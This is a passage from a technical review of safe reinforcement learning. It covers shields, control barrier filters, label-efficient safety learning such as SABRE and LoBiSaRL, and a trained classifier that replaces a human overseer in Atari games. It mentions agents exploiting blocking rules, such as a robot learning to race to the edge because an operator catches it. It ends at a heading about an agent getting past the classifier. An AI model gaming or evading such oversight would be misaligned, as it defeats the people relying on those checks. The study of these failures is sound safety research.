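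*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) similarly distinguishes states that are safe now from states that stay safe, but defines the second kind relative to a policy. A state with distance 4 and speed 3 is outside the "feasible set" of a policy that keeps its speed there, although a policy that brakes would stay safe. A shield needs the larger set of all recoverable states, because it can override the policy.

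### Solving a game against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the recoverable states from their temporal-logic rule and their model of the environment. For the stairs, the rule is G(distance > 0), where G means "always". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks the run and enters an error state if the run breaks the rule. The automaton's state also records relevant earlier steps. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton has to count the steps the robot spends there.

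The model, or abstraction, lists what can happen after each action but not how likely each outcome is. It only has to cover what matters for the rule. For the stairs rule, the robot's distance from the stairs and its speed are enough, even if its camera picks up much more.

The algorithm combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never reaches the error state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

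A computer can find this region by elimination. For the stairs, it starts with every state on the floor and deletes those from which every action leads to a fall, such as speed 3 at distance 2. It then deletes the states from which every action leads to a fall or a deleted state. This second pass deletes speed 3 at distance 3, because the best the robot can do is reach speed 2 at distance 1, which the first pass deleted. The third pass deletes speed 4 at distance 6. When a pass deletes nothing, the remaining states are the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that are certain to lead to one of them.

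The paper's main example is a 100-litre hot water tank whose inflow valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The resulting game has 602 states. The rule contains no 93-litre limit, but the shield forbids opening the valve above that level because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could fill the tank.

### Offering safe actions or correcting the choice

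A *preemptive* shield lists the safe actions before the agent chooses, and a *post-posed* shield corrects the agent's choice if it is unsafe. At distance 7 and speed 3, the stairs robot can safely slow down to 2 or stay at 3, but not speed up to 4. A preemptive shield offers it the two safe speeds. If the robot proposes 4 to a post-posed shield, the shield substitutes a safe action, perhaps 2, even if the policy ranks 3 higher. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one.

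The agent does not need to know about a post-posed shield, so an engineer can add one to a policy that has already finished training. A preemptive shield, by contrast, requires a learner that can handle a different set of actions at every step.

### What the shield guarantees, and on what model

As long as the environment does only what the abstraction allows, no run breaks the rule during training or afterwards, whatever actions the learner proposes. The proof relies on the fact that every state in the winning region has at least one action that keeps the run inside the region, whatever the environment does. The shield therefore always has an action to permit, and the run never reaches the error state.

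Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimum interference*, meaning that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the run so far, the action creates a risk of violation that no later behaviour can remove.

Both properties depend on the abstraction. Suppose the floor may be wet, so the robot can slide one cell further than planned whenever it moves. At speed 3, a shield whose model includes the slide requires a distance of at least 6 instead of 4. On a dry floor, this shield makes the robot brake two cells too early, but it still satisfies minimum interference because its model allows for a wet floor. The opposite mistake is worse, because a shield whose model omits the slide lets the robot reach distance 4 at speed 3, and a single slide while braking then sends it down the stairs.

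If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the system wins the game by default, because it only has to perform correctly in environments that fit the model. Every action then leads to a winning state, so the shield permits everything. The shield therefore stops protecting the robot just when the evidence shows that its model is wrong, and an engineer should at least set up an alarm for this.

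Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield and the environment as one larger decision problem. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one, under two conditions. First, the learner must be able to observe the shield's state, because otherwise the shield could permit an action on one occasion and block it on another that looks the same. A shield without memory, like the one for the stairs, does not need this condition. Second, if none of the agent's proposals is safe, the shield must pick the replacement by a rule that stays fixed throughout training. The learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy if the abstraction is too cautious.

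Computing the shield took at most 2 seconds in the experiments for which the paper reports a time. A simulated car that had to drive around a block without touching the walls never crashed with a shield and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the water tank experiment, learners with and without a shield found the optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed far less time. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and left performance unchanged. However, the test conditions favored the shield, because the grid-world shields used exact models and the Seaquest shield read depth and oxygen from the simulator while the agent saw only the screen.

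The most common objection to this approach is that it needs a model. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, point out that the computation grows exponentially with the dimensions of the state and action spaces, and that building a good model takes a lot of human work. In their method, the user specifies which actions are unsafe in which states, and the shield checks each proposed action against that specification. The user can also list actions that are safe but cannot be part of an optimal policy, which speeds up training because the agent never explores them. Their analysis covers only deterministic environments.

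This means the user, rather than the computer, has to plan ahead and know which speeds are too high at each distance. The method also assumes that an unsafe action immediately ends the episode with the lowest possible reward. Keeping speed 3 at distance 4 violates that assumption, because the robot spends another step on the floor before it falls. Politowicz and colleagues don't require a complete list and expect the agent to generalise from the listed cases. But the shield can block only the actions on the list, so its guarantee covers only those actions.

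### Shields for environments with chance

To win the game, the agent must stay safe against every possible event, however unlikely. If some remote accident is possible whatever the agent does, the winning region may be empty. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) therefore uses probabilities. For each available action, its shield computes the risk p, which is the probability of a violation within the next k steps if the agent acts as safely as possible after taking that action. The shield permits the action if δ · p is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ, between 0 and 1, sets the strictness. The safest action is always permitted, so the agent always has an action available.

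Suppose the stairs robot slides one cell too far in 10 per cent of its moves. At distance 4 and speed 3, it falls with probability 0.19 if it brakes at once and with certainty if it keeps its speed. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks keeping speed because 0.5 · 1 is more than 0.19. With δ = 0.1, it would allow keeping speed even though the robot is certain to fall. At distance 7, braking carries no risk and keeping speed 3 carries a risk of 0.27, so the shield blocks keeping speed for any positive δ. The rule is strictest where a perfectly safe action exists and most lenient where even the safest action is very risky.

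Könighofer and colleagues also allow an absolute limit λ on the risk of each action. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits only the safest one. The limit applies to each decision separately, so a hundred decisions with a risk of 1 per cent each could add up to a 63 per cent chance of a violation.

A shield can also permit an unsafe action if its horizon k is too short. On a dry floor, a robot at distance 10 that keeps speed 4 moves to distance 6. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it falls three steps later. A shield that checks three steps ahead computes distances 6, 3 and 1, finds no fall and permits the action. Checking a fourth step would detect the fall.

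Computing these risks for every state in advance is slow. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar task that took about six hours to compute with a horizon of 10 steps. Their own shield computes the risks online, while the agent is acting. It suits agents that only have to make decisions occasionally, such as a service robot that chooses a direction at the end of each corridor. While the robot travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risks of the robot's next choice for all the positions that other moving agents may have reached by the time it has to choose.

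They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player tries to collect apples and avoid collisions. With horizons of up to 17 steps, every computation they timed took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and the method sets no upper limit on it, so the agent must be able to wait for a late answer. In 100 games after training, a simple agent with its shield in place won 96, while one trained without a shield won 54.

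### Safety filters for continuous actions

A shield cannot list every safe action when actions are continuous, such as forces or steering angles, so a safety filter instead adjusts the proposed action, ideally as little as possible. A common tool is a control barrier function h, which depends on the state and is zero or positive only where the system can still avoid a violation. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

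For a robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared, stopping from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so a suitable function is h = distance − v²/4. If the filter lets h fall by at most 4h per second, the upper limit on acceleration is 2(4h/v − 1). At 1.5 metres from the stairs and 2 metres per second, h is 0.5 and the limit is 0, so if the policy proposes to accelerate, the filter makes the robot hold its speed. At 1 metre and the same speed, h is 0 and the limit is −2, which is full braking. The formula for h is simple here because the physics is simple, but for a walking robot or an arm that handles objects, finding a valid h is usually the hard part.

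Model predictive shielding, as Könighofer and colleagues describe it, uses a backup policy instead of a barrier function. Before each action, a model predicts whether the backup policy could still bring the system to lasting safety within k steps of that action. If not, the backup policy acts instead. For the robot on the grid, the backup policy might be to brake. If the agent proposes speeding up to 4 at distance 7 and speed 3, the action fails the test and the robot slows to 2, although staying at 3 would also have been safe. A shield that lists the safe actions interferes less because it lets the agent choose among them.

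Wagener and colleagues criticise many such methods for checking only that the next state is safe. This check works if every safe state has a safe action leading out of it, but that assumption fails at distance 3 in the stairs example.

### Intervention by comparison with a backup policy

Wagener and colleagues propose an intervention rule that also relies on a backup policy, μ, but compares risks instead of testing for lasting safety. Let Q(s, a) be the estimated probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action a in state s and μ acts from then on, with later violations discounted by γ. Let Q(s, μ) be the same estimate if μ acts from the start. The rule hands control to μ if

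Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where η is a small threshold. The left-hand side is the "advantage" of the action, measured in risk.

Let μ be full braking on a dry floor, with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05. At distance 4 and speed 3, braking has a risk of 0. Keeping speed leads to a fall two steps later, which counts as 0.99² ≈ 0.98, so μ takes over. At distance 3, braking also ends in a fall after two steps, and keeping speed ends in one immediately, which counts as 0.99. The difference is only 0.01, below η, so the rule does not intervene. A rule that blocked every action with a high Q would block everything at distance 3, even though the backup policy cannot save the robot there either. Because the rule compares the two risks, μ has to be safe only from the starting state, not from every state.

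With the rule in place, the discounted probability of a violation is at most

Q(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ),

where σ is the most by which Q may underestimate the risk over a single step. The division by 1 − γ makes the bound demanding. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, the second term is at least 5, which says nothing about a probability. (A sharper expression in the paper's proof gives 0.83 if the estimates are exact and the backup policy has no risk.) With η = 0.0001 and exact estimates, the rule adds at most one percentage point to the risk of the backup policy.

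The algorithm, SAILR, also trains the agent not to rely on the rule. Whenever μ takes over, SAILR records the episode in the learner's data as ending there with a reward of −1. This gives the learner an unconstrained problem, so it can use any standard algorithm. Wagener and colleagues prove that if the learner comes within ε of the best possible score on this problem, its risk once the rule is removed is at most ε higher than the bound above. Its reward is then at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε below that of any comparison policy, where P is the discounted probability that the comparison policy would trigger the rule.

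If each step earns between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward at γ = 0.99 can be as high as 100. If the comparison policy would trigger the rule in 1 per cent of runs, the agent's total reward falls short of that policy's by at most 2, plus ε. The safety bound is harder to use. With a penalty of 1, keeping the added risk below one percentage point requires the learner to come within 0.01 of the optimum, on a scale of 100, and nobody can verify this for a neural network on a realistic task. In theory, a larger penalty helps. Raising it from 1 to 100 divides the ε in the safety bound by 100, while the multiple of P in the reward bound only grows from 101 to 200.

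### Penalties, and life without the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways for a learner to treat an action that the shield blocked. The action can receive either a penalty or the reward of the action that replaced it. With the second option, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, because each one leads to a safe result. This does no harm while the shield stays on, and they advise keeping it on with either option. Penalties hurt performance in their larger grid world, where the only learner to find the optimal path ranked three actions and received no penalty.

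Könighofer and colleagues tested how agents trained with a shield perform without it. They trained Snake agents with rewards that encouraged them to take risks and cut off the opponent. Some shields only blocked actions, while others also subtracted 100 points from the agent's reward for each blocked action. After training, each policy played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
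|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no penalty (λ = 0.01) | 698 | 906 |
| Shield and penalty (λ = 0.01) | 776 | 919 |
| Shield and penalty (λ = 0.5) | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, the four policies were almost equally good, and none lost a game through a collision. When the shield was removed, the policies trained behind one won between 143 and 208 fewer games, while the policy trained without one won only 43 fewer. Penalties reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a policy learns less easily from a penalty than from an actual crash, because the penalty is for an action that might cause a collision several steps later. Strict blocking with penalties also clearly reduced a more cautious agent's collisions after the shield was removed, but training without a shield reduced them more.

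These results seem to conflict with SAILR's theoretical guarantee of a policy that is safe without intervention. SAILR's penalty is more severe in one respect, because a blocked action ends the learner's episode and it loses all later reward, while in Snake the game continues. The guarantee also applies only to a near-optimal learner, and the Snake experiment doesn't show whether its learners were near-optimal.

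The theory also requires the set of blocked actions to be "partial", meaning that the rule must leave the agent at least one allowed action in every state. Otherwise the agent may do best by heading for a state where every action is blocked, because the reward it collects on the way outweighs the penalty. For example, if the stairs robot earns reward for speed and an operator catches it whenever its next move would end in a fall, it could learn to race to the edge without ever falling in training.

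Wagener and colleagues saw something similar with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed and must keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. One intervention rule predicted the height only one action ahead and reset the runner if the height would leave that range. It prevented all violations in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without it. They think this probably happened because the blocked set was not partial. Rules that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were consistently safe on their own.

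All versions of SAILR had far fewer violations during training than constrained policy optimisation and two Lagrangian methods. On the half-cheetah, they had fewer by orders of magnitude, and their rewards after training were comparable to those of constrained policy optimisation. On a second task, where a robot is rewarded for circling fast but must stay in a narrower region, SAILR did better than all three other methods in both reward and safety. The risk estimates in these experiments used a cost that starts rising near the unsafe region, so the rules intervened earlier than the theory requires.

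Hao and colleagues try to build foresight into the policy itself, without blocking anything. A neural network learns a risk value F for each state x, defined by

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) · E[F(next state)],

where s(x) is 0 if the state satisfies every constraint and moves towards 1 as the violation gets worse. In a deterministic environment, F is 0 exactly where the current policy will never violate a constraint. If s could only be 0 or 1, F for a robot that brakes at distance 3 and speed 3 would be γ², or 0.98 at γ = 0.99. The learner therefore receives a strong warning two steps before the fall, while the robot is still on the floor.

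Each update then combines the direction that raises reward with the direction that lowers F. If the two conflict, the algorithm first removes from each the part that works against the other. Hao and colleagues prove that this update raises reward and lowers risk if the step is small enough and the directions are exact. In practice, the directions are estimated from sampled runs, so they are never exact. On an emergency-braking task, the learned boundary between recoverable and lost states followed the true one over most of the state space. The policy stayed safe from every starting state they evaluated, and its reward was on average 1.05 per cent below the optimum. Nothing stops an unsafe action during training, so the method suits a simulator better than a real robot near stairs.

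## Asking for few labels while never acting unsafely

Shields and filters need a rule or a model before training starts. When nobody can write the rule down, the agent has to learn it from the oracle. Trial and error would lead to violations, but the agent can avoid them if it takes only actions it can already prove safe and can use the oracle's answers to learn about actions it has not taken.

### Numeric readings and smoothness

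Staying safe with few labels is easiest when the oracle returns a number that changes gradually. Suppose a robot explores unfamiliar ground with a sensor that measures its safety margin. The robot is safe while the margin is above zero, and the margin changes by at most 1 per metre. A reading of 3 at the starting point proves that every point less than 3 metres away is safe. Further readings can extend this region. If the robot moves 2 metres and reads 2.5 there, it can safely continue in that direction to any point less than 4.5 metres from the start.

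Many methods replace the fixed limit of 1 per metre with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty band for every point. The band is narrow near past readings and wide far from them. The agent goes only where the lower edge of the band is safe. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) cite a notable 2016 method of this kind by Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, which satisfies the constraint with high probability, but whose guarantee assumes known and deterministic transitions. For example, it must be certain that driving 2 metres north takes the robot 2 metres north, because a slip could carry it out of the region proven safe.

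Vignola and colleagues drop this requirement. Their algorithm draws M random models of how the environment might behave from a Gaussian process, and the policy has to keep its expected cost within a tightened budget under all of them. If at least one model is close to the truth, the real cost stays within the budget too. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ))),

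where d is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics can stray from the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.01, B = 2 and φ = 1, one state variable requires 91 models and four require about 750,000. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

### Why a yes or no extrapolates less

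Suppose an agent handles requests to run a centrifuge. Each request specifies a speed, as a fraction of the maximum, and the agent either runs the machine or declines. Runs are safe up to an unknown speed limit. If the safety margin falls linearly with speed, two exact readings of it would reveal the limit, but safe labels at speeds 0.1 and 0.2 show only that the limit is at least 0.2.

An agent that gets labels only for the runs it carries out would therefore never go faster than 0.2, because a safe label at one speed doesn't prove that a higher speed is safe. To go faster, it has to ask about runs it has declined. The oracle used by Bennett and colleagues lets the agent decline a request for 0.5 and ask afterwards whether the run would have been safe.

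### Acting only on what every candidate allows

Bennett and colleagues' algorithm, SABRE, starts with a set of candidate safety functions, each of which marks every pair of state and action as safe or unsafe. For the centrifuge, the candidates could be all rules of the form "safe up to speed c". Each label eliminates the candidates that contradict it. The *region of disagreement* for an action is the set of states in which the remaining candidates disagree about whether the action is safe.

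Once a run at 0.3 has been labeled safe and one at 0.7 unsafe, the speed limit must lie between those speeds. Runs up to 0.3 are therefore safe and runs at 0.7 or above are not, so more labels for them would add nothing. The agent accepts requests up to 0.3 and declines all others, but asks for labels only on those between 0.3 and 0.7.

This saves many labels. Suppose 1,000 requests, spread evenly over all speeds, arrive in random order, and the true limit is 0.6. About 600 requests are below the limit, and one of these needs a label only if it is faster than all the earlier ones below the limit. The chance is 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, which adds up to about 7 labels. By the same reasoning, the 400 requests above the limit need between 6 and 7. In total, the agent needs labels for about 14 of the 1,000 requests. With a million requests, it would need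 about 27.

The saving in labels depends on requests arriving in random order. If someone always requested the speed in the middle of the disputed range, every request would need a label. In reinforcement learning the order is not random, because the agent's policy affects which states it meets, and the policy keeps changing.

### SABRE's two loops

Bennett and colleagues first consider a simple approach in which the agent pursues reward, switches to a policy known to be safe whenever it meets a disputed state, and asks about that state later. They see two problems. The agent may keep collecting reward in familiar places and never resolve the disputes it must resolve to find a better policy. It may also follow a different policy in every episode, so the usual theory of active learning, which applies to a fixed source of examples, gives no limit on the number of labels.

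SABRE instead sends the agent to look for disputed states:

1. At the start of an epoch, the algorithm fixes the set of permitted policies. These are the policies that are safe under every remaining candidate, plus the policy known to be safe from the outset.
2. It replaces the task's reward with a reward of 1 for each disputed state and 0 for every other state.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds the permitted policy that collects the most of this reward.
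4. The agent runs that policy for a batch of episodes. The oracle then labels every disputed action in the states the agent met.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat a set number of times, after which a new epoch begins with a larger set of permitted policies.
6. After the last epoch, the learning algorithm optimises the real reward over the policies that are then permitted.

The learning algorithm in step 3 must stay within the permitted policies while it experiments. Bennett and colleagues suggest a layer that replaces any action not yet known to be safe with the action the safe policy would take. This layer is a post-posed shield whose rule comes from the labels.

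There is one epoch for each of the H steps in an episode, since a cleaning robot, for example, cannot ask about the second room until it knows that it may pass through the first door. In the first epoch, the robot resolves nearly all its uncertainty about the states in which episodes begin. Each later epoch does the same for the next step, until disputed states are rare at every step of any safe policy.

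The algorithm can stop while some states are still disputed. Let U be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting a disputed state during an episode. A copy of the best safe policy that switches to the known safe policy in disputed states behaves differently only in episodes that meet one. An episode earns at most H, so the copy loses at most H · U in expected reward. With 50 steps and a permitted loss of 0.5, U can be as high as 1 per cent.

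### What the theorem guarantees

SABRE's agent is certain never to take an unsafe action, during training or afterwards, provided that the true constraint is among the candidates (*realisability*) and the initial safe policy really is always safe. This is because correct labels never eliminate the true constraint, so a policy that is safe under every remaining candidate is also safe under the true one.

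Near-optimality holds only with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the expected reward of the final policy is at most ε below that of the best safe policy. This result needs three further assumptions:

- The underlying learning algorithm reliably finds near-optimal policies for any reward.
- A limited number of policies, d_Π, together cover every part of the environment that any permitted policy visits. In a problem with S states, S policies are enough, one for each state.
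- The region of disagreement shrinks in proportion as the remaining candidates get closer to the truth. A number called the disagreement coefficient, bounded by d_θ, measures how large the region can be relative to the candidates' errors.

Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most proportional to

A · H² · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · d_Π · d_θ² · d_VC,

where A is the number of actions and d_VC, the VC dimension, measures how rich the set of candidates is. For "safe up to speed c" it is 1. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound on labels doubles, while the bound on episodes grows at least a hundredfold. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the labels by 4 and the episodes by at least 16.

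The ordinary learning algorithm also needs its own episodes, which can make up most of the total. For a standard method on a problem with S states, Bennett and colleagues give a bound on the total that grows with H⁸ · S⁴ · A/ε², so doubling H multiplies the bound by 256. The theorem therefore limits the number of questions a person must answer much more tightly than the number of episodes the robot must run.

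Their small test had 4 actions, episodes of 5 steps and 21 hidden states. One path gave high reward but let the agent learn about safety only slowly, while another gave less reward but let it learn quickly. They ran SABRE for 7,000 episodes and repeated this 5 times. The agent took no unsafe actions and asked for labels on roughly 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it met. That is about 70 labels if only the actions it took count as met, and about 280 if all four actions in each state count. SABRE lost reward at first, while it explored the path that gave faster learning, but ended with a near-optimal policy. The same learning algorithm without SABRE reached a similar reward more directly but took many unsafe actions. The candidates were linear rules over features supplied to the agent, so the experiment did not test what happens when the candidates are wrong.

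### When the true constraint is not a candidate

Suppose the centrifuge resonates around half speed. A run at 0.5 would shake it apart, but a run at 0.8 is safe because the machine passes through 0.5 too quickly to be damaged. The agent still assumes that runs are safe up to some limit. It asks about 0.8, and the oracle correctly labels it safe. After this one label, every remaining candidate has a limit of at least 0.8, so 0.5 is safe under all of them. When a request for 0.5 arrives, the agent accepts it without asking, and the centrifuge shakes apart.

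If the request for 0.5 had come first, the agent would have declined it and learned that 0.5 was unsafe. The speed 0.8 would then have been unsafe under every remaining candidate, so the agent would have declined it forever without asking. It would have lost reward but done no damage. Which mistake the agent makes depends only on the order of the requests.

An agent that asks one question at a time never detects that its assumption is wrong. It asks only when the remaining candidates disagree, so every answer fits at least one of them. SABRE asks in batches, and if one batch contains both 0.5 and 0.8 while both are in dispute, the two labels together eliminate every candidate. This exposes the error, but only if the software checks whether any candidates remain. SABRE's definition, read literally, would then permit every policy, because no candidate is left to rule any out. A shield fails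 in the same way when the environment does something its model excludes.

A larger set of candidates helps, but the agent may need more labels. Suppose the agent instead assumes that there may be one forbidden band of speeds anywhere on the scale. Until it finds an unsafe speed, every new request could fall inside a narrow band, so it has to ask about all of them. If the band contains 1 per cent of requests, finding the first unsafe speed takes 100 labels on average. If there is no band, the agent never stops asking. The assumption about the disagreement coefficient excludes cases like this. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on realisability a major limitation and leave removing it to future work.

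Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, need no set of candidates, but they must observe failures first. A person watches a fixed policy, possibly in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The method stores the states in which the N stopped runs ended. During later runs, it raises an alarm if the robot comes within a certain distance of a stored state. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique based on ranking, sets this distance. If a future failure comes from the same source as the stored ones, its distance to the nearest stored failure is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 comparable distances. With the threshold set at the right rank, the alarm therefore misses at most a fraction ε of failures on average, whatever the unsafe region's shape.

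For a miss rate of 5 per cent, the method needs at least 19 observed failures. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the guarantee raises the alarm everywhere. For the centrifuge, failures around 0.5 would produce alarms around 0.5, regardless of where else runs are safe. The guarantee applies to the policy the person watched. Once training changes that policy, failures may come from elsewhere, so the method suits checks on a finished policy better than it suits SABRE's exploration.

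### Long-term safety without an always-safe policy

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto object to SABRE's other assumption, that the agent can fall back on a known safe policy in any state. A racing driver travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, one metre from a brick wall, can no longer avoid a crash. SABRE can keep the agent out of unrecoverable states only if the oracle rejects the earlier actions that lead to them.

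The LoBiSaRL algorithm requires that all actions from the current step to the end of the episode are safe, with probability at least 1 − δ. It receives a label, possibly a wrong one, for each action the agent takes, and does not choose which actions to ask about. Its model gives each state-action pair a safety score, a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. A higher score means the action is more likely to be safe.

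The designer supplies a *conservative* policy instead of a safe one. It only has to keep the state from changing much in one step, such as by driving a car at a low constant speed. If features also change smoothly with states and actions, the score can fall only by a limited amount per step, and this limit is larger when the agent departs from the conservative policy. In the theory, the agent therefore compares the lowest score that the evidence allows with three quantities before each action: the score required at the end, the loss that the conservative policy could cause by then, and the loss from the agent's departures from that policy.

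Suppose an episode has 50 steps and should be entirely safe with probability 0.99. If every step carries the same risk, each must be safe with probability 0.9998, which corresponds to a score of 8.5 under the usual logistic model. (The theorem as printed uses 1 − μ(z), the probability that a step is unsafe, but it should use μ(z), the probability that the step is safe.) If the score is now at least 12 and the conservative policy could lower it by 0.04 per step, it could fall by 2 over 50 steps, which leaves a margin of 1.5 for departures from that policy. Over 100 steps, the conservative policy alone could lower the score by 4, to 8, which is too low, so the agent would fail the test at the first step.

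The lower limit on the score comes from smoothness early in training and from the labels later, when there are enough of them to give a tighter estimate. The agent can then depart further from the conservative policy.

Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 random grid worlds in which the agent went in its intended direction 80 per cent of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76 per cent of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. A version that checked only the current action earned 86 per cent but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average, because unintended moves sometimes took it into states with no safe action. The comparison did not include SABRE.

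Foresight therefore reduced reward by about ten percentage points in this test. LoBiSaRL also assumes realisability. Its guarantee fails if the score is not a weighted sum of the chosen features, or if the environment changes faster than the designer's constants allow.

### Asking a mentor when nothing can be undone

SABRE and LoBiSaRL both learn over many episodes, and the agent returns to a starting state for each one. A deployed agent may have no such reset. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has to act well from the first step. Before it acts, it can ask a mentor, who shows which action they would take. The agent's score is the probability that it gets through all steps without a catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

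Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average error approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but one fatal mistake ends the run. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero.

Their first result is negative. In general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This is true even if they assume *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

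The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Total regret and the rate of questions then both approach zero as the number of steps grows. Rules like "safe up to speed c" fail the learnability condition for adversarial inputs, because an adversary who always requests the middle of the disputed range can force questions without end. They satisfy it if the requests are random enough not to concentrate on a few speeds. The known class plays the same role as SABRE's set of candidates, so this result also depends on realisability.

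*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn reward. The number of questions the agent asks and its shortfall in reward relative to the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent can therefore become self-sufficient in an environment without resets, even if it never sees the same state twice.

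However, the rate can be very slow. The bound on lost reward grows with T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Leaving out constants, after a million steps the bound allows an average loss of about 3 per cent per step with one dimension and 53 per cent with ten. Plaut and colleagues also use a different benchmark from SABRE's. They compare the agent with a mentor who may be far from optimal, whereas SABRE's oracle only judges actions, and the agent can become much better at the task than the person who labels them.

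### Noisy judges and averaged safety

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses yes-or-no judgements, but from many evaluators who may disagree. In its model, the share of evaluators who approve a trajectory depends on how far the trajectory is from the threshold. If 50 per cent approve, the trajectory is exactly at the threshold, and if 73 per cent approve, its margin under the usual logistic model is about 1. Enough noisy answers therefore give an estimate of the margin, whereas asking a noise-free oracle the same question repeatedly shows only which side of the threshold the trajectory is on.

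Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies every constraint with a known margin. It estimates the current margins from the answers, subtracts an allowance for error, and limits each update so that no margin can fall by more than half. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the constraints, including the slightly altered policies it runs to learn which changes help. But the constraints limit only an average, as in a CMDP, whereas SABRE rules out every unsafe action.

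The number of labels needed is also far higher. The leading term in the number of judgements grows with 1/ε⁸, up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies it by 256. The exponent is this large because training takes about 1/ε² updates, each update needs about 1/ε⁴ trajectories, and each trajectory needs about 1/ε² evaluators. Each update needs that many trajectories because small errors in a margin matter most near the boundary. SABRE's logarithmic growth depends on noiseless labels and a set of candidates that contains the truth, so much of the difference comes from dropping those assumptions.

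In a synthetic test with 6 states and 3 constraints, none of Chen and colleagues' policies violated a constraint in any of 10 runs. A method that adjusts Lagrange multipliers got closer to the best reward, but about two thirds of its policies broke a constraint. Chen and colleagues also adjusted 8 parameters attached to a 3-billion-parameter language model, and by their estimates every policy they ran again stayed within the limit. Each of the 300 updates used 1,024 responses and 256 simulated evaluators per response, so the experiment needed nearly 79 million safety judgements.

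## Training a classifier to replace the human overseer

A person can protect an agent, starting with its first step, by blocking every catastrophic action, but can't do this for the millions of steps that deep reinforcement learning can take. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on the person's decisions so that it could take over the blocking.

### The experiment in three Atari games

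For about 4.5 hours, a researcher watched a new agent play a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent received a penalty each time. The software stored each game image with the proposed action and a label showing whether the overseer had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained the classifier, a small neural network, to predict these labels. The classifier replaced the overseer, and the agent trained at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

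The researchers chose one kind of catastrophe for each game. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the barriers that protect the player, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The classifier gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the action if its score exceeds a threshold. The researchers favoured a low threshold because a false negative, which lets a catastrophe through, is worse than a false positive, which only blocks a safe action. The threshold can start low enough to block many safe actions, then rise until the agent can learn the game. But no usable threshold will block a catastrophic action that the classifier scores near 0.

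The researchers trained the classifier to block actions, not to choose replacements. In Pong, the paddle moved up whenever the classifier blocked an action. In Space Invaders, the agent still moved but did not shoot. In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again. The software never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had at least one action available.

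With the classifier overseeing them, the agents played Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At the lower rate, 16 million frames would still include about 1,600 deaths.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the classifier

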